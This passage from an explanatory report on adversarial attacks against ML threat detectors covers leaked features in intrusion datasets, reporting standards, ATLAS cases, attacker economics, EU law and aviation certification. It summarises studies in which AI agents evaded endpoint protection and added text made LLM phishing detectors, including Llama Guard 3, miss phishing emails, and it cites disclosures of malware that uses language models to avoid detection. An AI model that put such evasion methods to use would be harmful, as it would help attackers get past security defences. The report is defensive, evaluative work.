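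Leaked identifiers may have inflated some clean scores in the July study, as they may have for Raj and colleagues' random forest. Rajhans and Khawarey removed addresses and timestamps from HIKARI-2021, but the ten features they used from NF-ToN-IoT include both port numbers. They warn that the 0.998 accuracy there may reflect leaked labels. The public UNSW-NB15 file has 45 columns, including a row number. They dropped one column, used another as the label and report 43 features, so the row number may have stayed in, although elsewhere they count 42 features. A tester can check for leaks by retraining without the suspicious columns or by testing on a later recording from other machines.

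About 7% of the flows in HIKARI-2021 are attacks, but the July study rebalanced the classes by sampling equal numbers of attacks and harmless flows. Precision and F1 would be higher on such a sample than on a real network.

Results from very small classes or samples are imprecise. The rarest class in Basuki and Kurniasih's test had seven examples. Even if a detector catches all seven, its true recall could be as low as about 65%. The July study used 120 items for HopSkipJump, which gives a margin of error of up to nine percentage points.

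A defence that works on old network traffic may not work on today's, much of which is encrypted. The UNSW-NB15 dataset dates from 2015, and Meyers also used a cleaned version of data from a 1999 competition.

**Thresholds retuned after the attack.** In the earlier F1 screening example, the attack cut recall to 40% and F1 to 0.537. If the tester then lowers the threshold so that recall rises to 60% and the false-alarm rate doubles to 2%, F1 rises to 0.674, a recovery of 35% without any defence. To avoid crediting this gain to a defence, the tester should set the thresholds for the systems with and without the defence on clean data, at the same false-alarm rate, before running the attack.

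### What a trustworthy report must state

- What the attacker wants, knows and may change, and whether the altered inputs correspond to real objects, files or traffic.
- How the attack took account of every part of the defence.
- The attack software and version, with the loss, number of steps, step size and restarts.
- Results for FGSM, PGD and at least one attack that needs no gradient, on the same items and over a range of budgets.
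- The clean, attacked and defended scores, with the numbers of threats, misses, false alarms and unanswered items.
- The source and date of the data, the columns removed, the way the data was split and the size of each class.
- The alarm threshold, and when and on which data the tester set it.
- The number of repetitions and the spread of their results.

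## Do real attackers do this, and what must operators test?

Criminals evade deployed security classifiers, and in the documented cases they used simple changes made by hand or, more recently, with help from language models. No known incident involves a criminal using a model's gradients. From December 2, 2027, EU law will require developers of high-risk AI systems to protect them against adversarial examples, but this requirement does not directly cover most of the detectors described so far. Aviation authorities certify detection software without saying publicly whether they test it against evasion attacks.

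### Documented cases

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, runs ATLAS, a public collection of attack techniques and case studies involving AI systems. MITRE labels some cases as incidents, meaning real attacks, and others as exercises by researchers.

PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, an unofficial copy of the ATLAS record, describes an incident involving a commercial phishing website detector. Phishers altered company logos by hand and evaded the model that looks for imitations of known brands. Other parts of the product still caught the sites, so a test of that model alone would have counted these as successful attacks.

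MITRE cites losses of over $77 million from an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system, though that system was not used to detect threats.

Two other ATLAS records describe tests by researchers. In one, PromptRiskDB reports, researchers used a substitute model's gradients to craft malware files, most of which evaded the real antimalware model. In the other, PromptRiskDB's *Evasion of Deep Learning Detector for Malware C&C Traffic*, the security company Palo Alto Networks attacked a model it had built to resemble its production detector. The company did not attack the production detector itself, so this test is weaker evidence about that detector.

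*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed supposedly real-world cases, most of them from ATLAS, and found reasons to discount many. In some cases, researchers had attacked a real product without malice, and it was unclear who else would want to attack it. In others, the attack would not have achieved what a real attacker wants. Since then, *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) has reported more than 20 new case studies and a filter that separates emerging techniques from mature ones, but much of the new material concerns language models and AI agents.

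These records cannot show how often evasion happens. A successful evasion raises no alarm, and a victim who later discovers the missed threat may never learn why the detector missed it.

### Do real attackers compute gradients?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue that attackers defeat machine learning systems with simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore given adversarial defences low priority. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms involving AI, and found no incident caused by adversarial examples or the use of gradients.

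They then obtained data from a security company's phishing website detector. In July 2022 alone, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to check by hand. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data. When Apruzzese and colleagues examined a small subset of the rest, they found tricks that have been known for decades. (The ATLAS phishing record appears to describe the same case, so the two are probably one piece of evidence.)

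However, the sample contains only pages that scored close to the detector's threshold. An attacker who lowers the score as far as possible, as Biggio and colleagues assumed, would produce pages that score far below the threshold, and nobody would have sent those for checking. The data show that simple tricks are common but cannot rule out better attacks. Apruzzese and colleagues concede that they cannot yet prove their claim.

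Their economic argument, which does not depend on that sample, is that an attacker will choose the cheapest method that works. Researchers usually measure cost by counting queries to the detector, which leaves out people's time. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector, the winning team needed only 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team needed 608 and submitted first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

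Real systems are also harder to attack than a single model tested alone. The first layers of Facebook's spam detection system block large-scale attacks, including those that rely on many queries. The system's response combines several layers and comes after a delay, so a spammer cannot easily tell which change worked.

*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a paper on network intrusion detectors, takes the same view. It cites the obstacles described earlier, such as attackers' lack of access to the model and the links between features, and considers blind changes, which need no knowledge of the model, the most practical attack. The paper is not a neutral source on this point, because it promotes a low-overhead alternative to the usual defences.

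But attackers may not need gradients to optimise an attack. Nasr and colleagues, who attacked the model that sorts Gmail attachments by file type, point out that an attacker could try random changes and keep the best one each time. Gradients mainly make the search faster. Nasr and colleagues report that Gmail now uses their defence.

### Cheap automation

If low cost explains why attackers prefer simple tricks, cheaper automation could change their choice. Suppose a successful attack is worth $V$, a method succeeds with probability $s$, and each attempt costs $c$. The expected profit per attempt is

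$$sV - c.$$

Let $V$ be $100. A simple trick that costs $1 and works 10% of the time earns $9 on average. An optimised attack that works 60% of the time but takes $100 of an expert's time loses $40. If an AI agent can do the expert's work for $5, the optimised attack earns $55 and becomes the better choice.

*To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that AI agents do not have to be expert hackers, because what matters is how they change the cost and scale of cyberattacks in general. Attackers could then target small or unusual systems that were not previously worth the effort.

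*BypassGym* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) measured how often AI agents could evade endpoint protection, the software that blocks malicious programs on a computer. In a closed laboratory, agents built on five small language models tried to get three standard test payloads past six commercial products, and succeeded in 71 of 90 runs (79%). Without an agent, the default payloads got through in only 3 of 18 tests. Many of the successful runs took less than 20 minutes.

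Agents built on the best model succeeded in 17 of 18 runs, but agents succeeded in only 5 of 15 against Bitdefender, the hardest product to evade. Detailed feedback after a failed attempt helped the agents improve, but a pass-or-fail result alone did not. Limiting what outsiders can learn from a detector may therefore still slow an automated attacker.

For the 79% figure, Yuan and colleagues counted a run as successful if the product failed to stop the program, even if it raised an alert. A security team that acts on alerts might therefore have caught some of these attacks. The agents also had up to ten rounds to succeed, whereas each default payload had one chance. And these products combine many kinds of detection, so the result does not show how easily a trained classifier alone can be evaded.

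Phishing detectors based on language models can fail against even simpler changes. *Same Attack, Different Judge* (2026) added prepared text to 100 phishing emails. The most effective addition against a detector called JEV made it miss 29% of the emails it had previously flagged. Another addition had no effect on JEV but made Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier, miss 62% of the phishing it had caught. Operators cannot assume that a change that fails against one detector will fail against another.

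There is also evidence that real attackers use language models to try to evade detection. Yuan and colleagues cite a Google disclosure about malware that uses a language model to rewrite its own code in an attempt to avoid detection. They also cite an Anthropic disclosure about a criminal with only basic programming skills who used a language model to develop and sell ransomware that evades detection. They give no evasion rate for either case.

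None of this evidence shows criminals computing gradients. The agents in *BypassGym* worked by trial and revision, which fits the claim by Apruzzese and colleagues that attackers choose whatever takes little effort. But the new evidence weakens the case for giving evasion low priority, because attackers can now automate some of the skilled work that used to make better attacks hard.

### What the law requires

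Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It names adversarial examples, which it defines as "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". Developers must take measures, where appropriate, to prevent, detect and respond to these inputs. Developers must also state the system's accuracy and the metrics they used in its instructions. The article does not specify an attack, a perturbation budget or a minimum score.

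The duty was due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it. The amendment came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new date as December 2, 2027 for uses listed as high-risk in the Act's Annex III. Leaseurope, a trade association, gives August 2, 2028 for high-risk AI built into products. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* says the delay was partly meant to give companies access to technical standards before the duties begin. Those standards could supply the detail that Article 15 lacks.

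Most detectors covered so far are not on the high-risk list:

- **Fraud detectors.** The list includes credit scoring but exempts systems that detect financial fraud.
- **Malware and intrusion detectors.** The list includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's preamble says that components used solely for cybersecurity do not count.
- **Airport scanners.** Aviation security equipment has its own EU rules. Article 102 of the AI Act tells lawmakers to take the high-risk requirements into account when they write new rules for approving AI-based equipment, so Article 15 reaches scanners only indirectly.

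Remote face recognition is on the list, so Article 15 will apply to it directly, but the developer still has the main duty. Organisations that use the system must follow the developer's instructions, assign people to oversee it and monitor how it works, but the Act does not explicitly require them to run evasion attacks.

Official guidance recommends that operators do more, but it is voluntary. Under the UK government's January 2025 code of practice on the cybersecurity of AI, operators should test a system before deployment, with support from its developers. The 2025 NIST report and its 2026 draft revision define common terms that operators can use to describe such tests.

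An operator that wants evidence of robustness will usually have to require it in the purchase contract. The incidents suggest that testing should start with simple, predetermined changes to the input, then add an automated search for changes that evade detection, with a realistic limit on queries. Apruzzese and colleagues recommend defining the attacker in relation to the whole system, because a real attacker has to get past all of it.

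### How aviation authorities certify detection software

In Europe, a manufacturer can submit its software to the Common Evaluation Process of the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC), an organisation of national aviation authorities. An older ECAC presentation published by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, describes the steps. ECAC assigns the equipment to a test centre, which applies a common test method. A management group endorses the report, member states receive the results, and ECAC publishes the names of systems that meet the standard.

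ECAC's *Common Evaluation Process (CEP) of security equipment* states that each member state's own authority decides on approval and certification, and that an ECAC evaluation is neither. Vendors still often call the evaluation result "ECAC certification".

In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) certifies detection software. TSA says that after a laboratory tests a technology, TSA staff assess cybersecurity and human factors and collect data at an airport.

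Two suppliers of software that finds prohibited items in scans have now been through both systems.

| Supplier | Dutch approval | ECAC evaluation | TSA certification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smiths Detection | October 2024 | April 2026 | August 2026 |
| SeeTrue | April 2025 | January 2026 | July 2026 |

(Most of these dates are those of company announcements, including ASDNews' *Smiths Detection Becomes 1st and Only Supplier* (2024), Airport Improvement's *Smiths Detection achieves TSA Level 2AB certification for checkpoint screening* (2026) and two by SeeTrue (2026). The approvals may cover different versions of the software.)

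The public record doesn't show whether any of these tests included evasion attacks. ECAC lists the approved configurations but not their detection rates, and SeeTrue, in announcing its TSA certification, said only that its software meets the agency's detection standard. TSA's cybersecurity assessment could include attacks on the classifier, but it could equally cover only networks, passwords and software updates. Authorities have good reason to keep detection standards secret, since publishing them would help attackers, but they could disclose whether systems undergo adversarial testing without revealing the attacks or the scores.

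In an HSToday opinion piece, a writer with more than 20 years in aviation security complains that years often pass between identifying a new threat and deploying a countermeasure. The writer blames the time needed for standards, certification and procurement, and argues that this rigour, once a strength, is becoming a vulnerability.

The table gives the complaint some support, because Smiths Detection's US certification came 22 months after its first approval. But the dates do not show how much of that time the authorities took and how much the company spent preparing. Updates to approved software may also be quicker. ECAC (2026) lists Smiths Detection's software by exact algorithm version, and the entry has three dates, from April 10 to July 28, 2026.

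Approving each version separately could still make it harder to keep a detector robust. McFadden and colleagues kept Android detectors robust by retraining them every month with new adversarial examples. A scanner manufacturer that did the same would produce twelve new versions a year, and an authority might have to check each one before an airport could use it.
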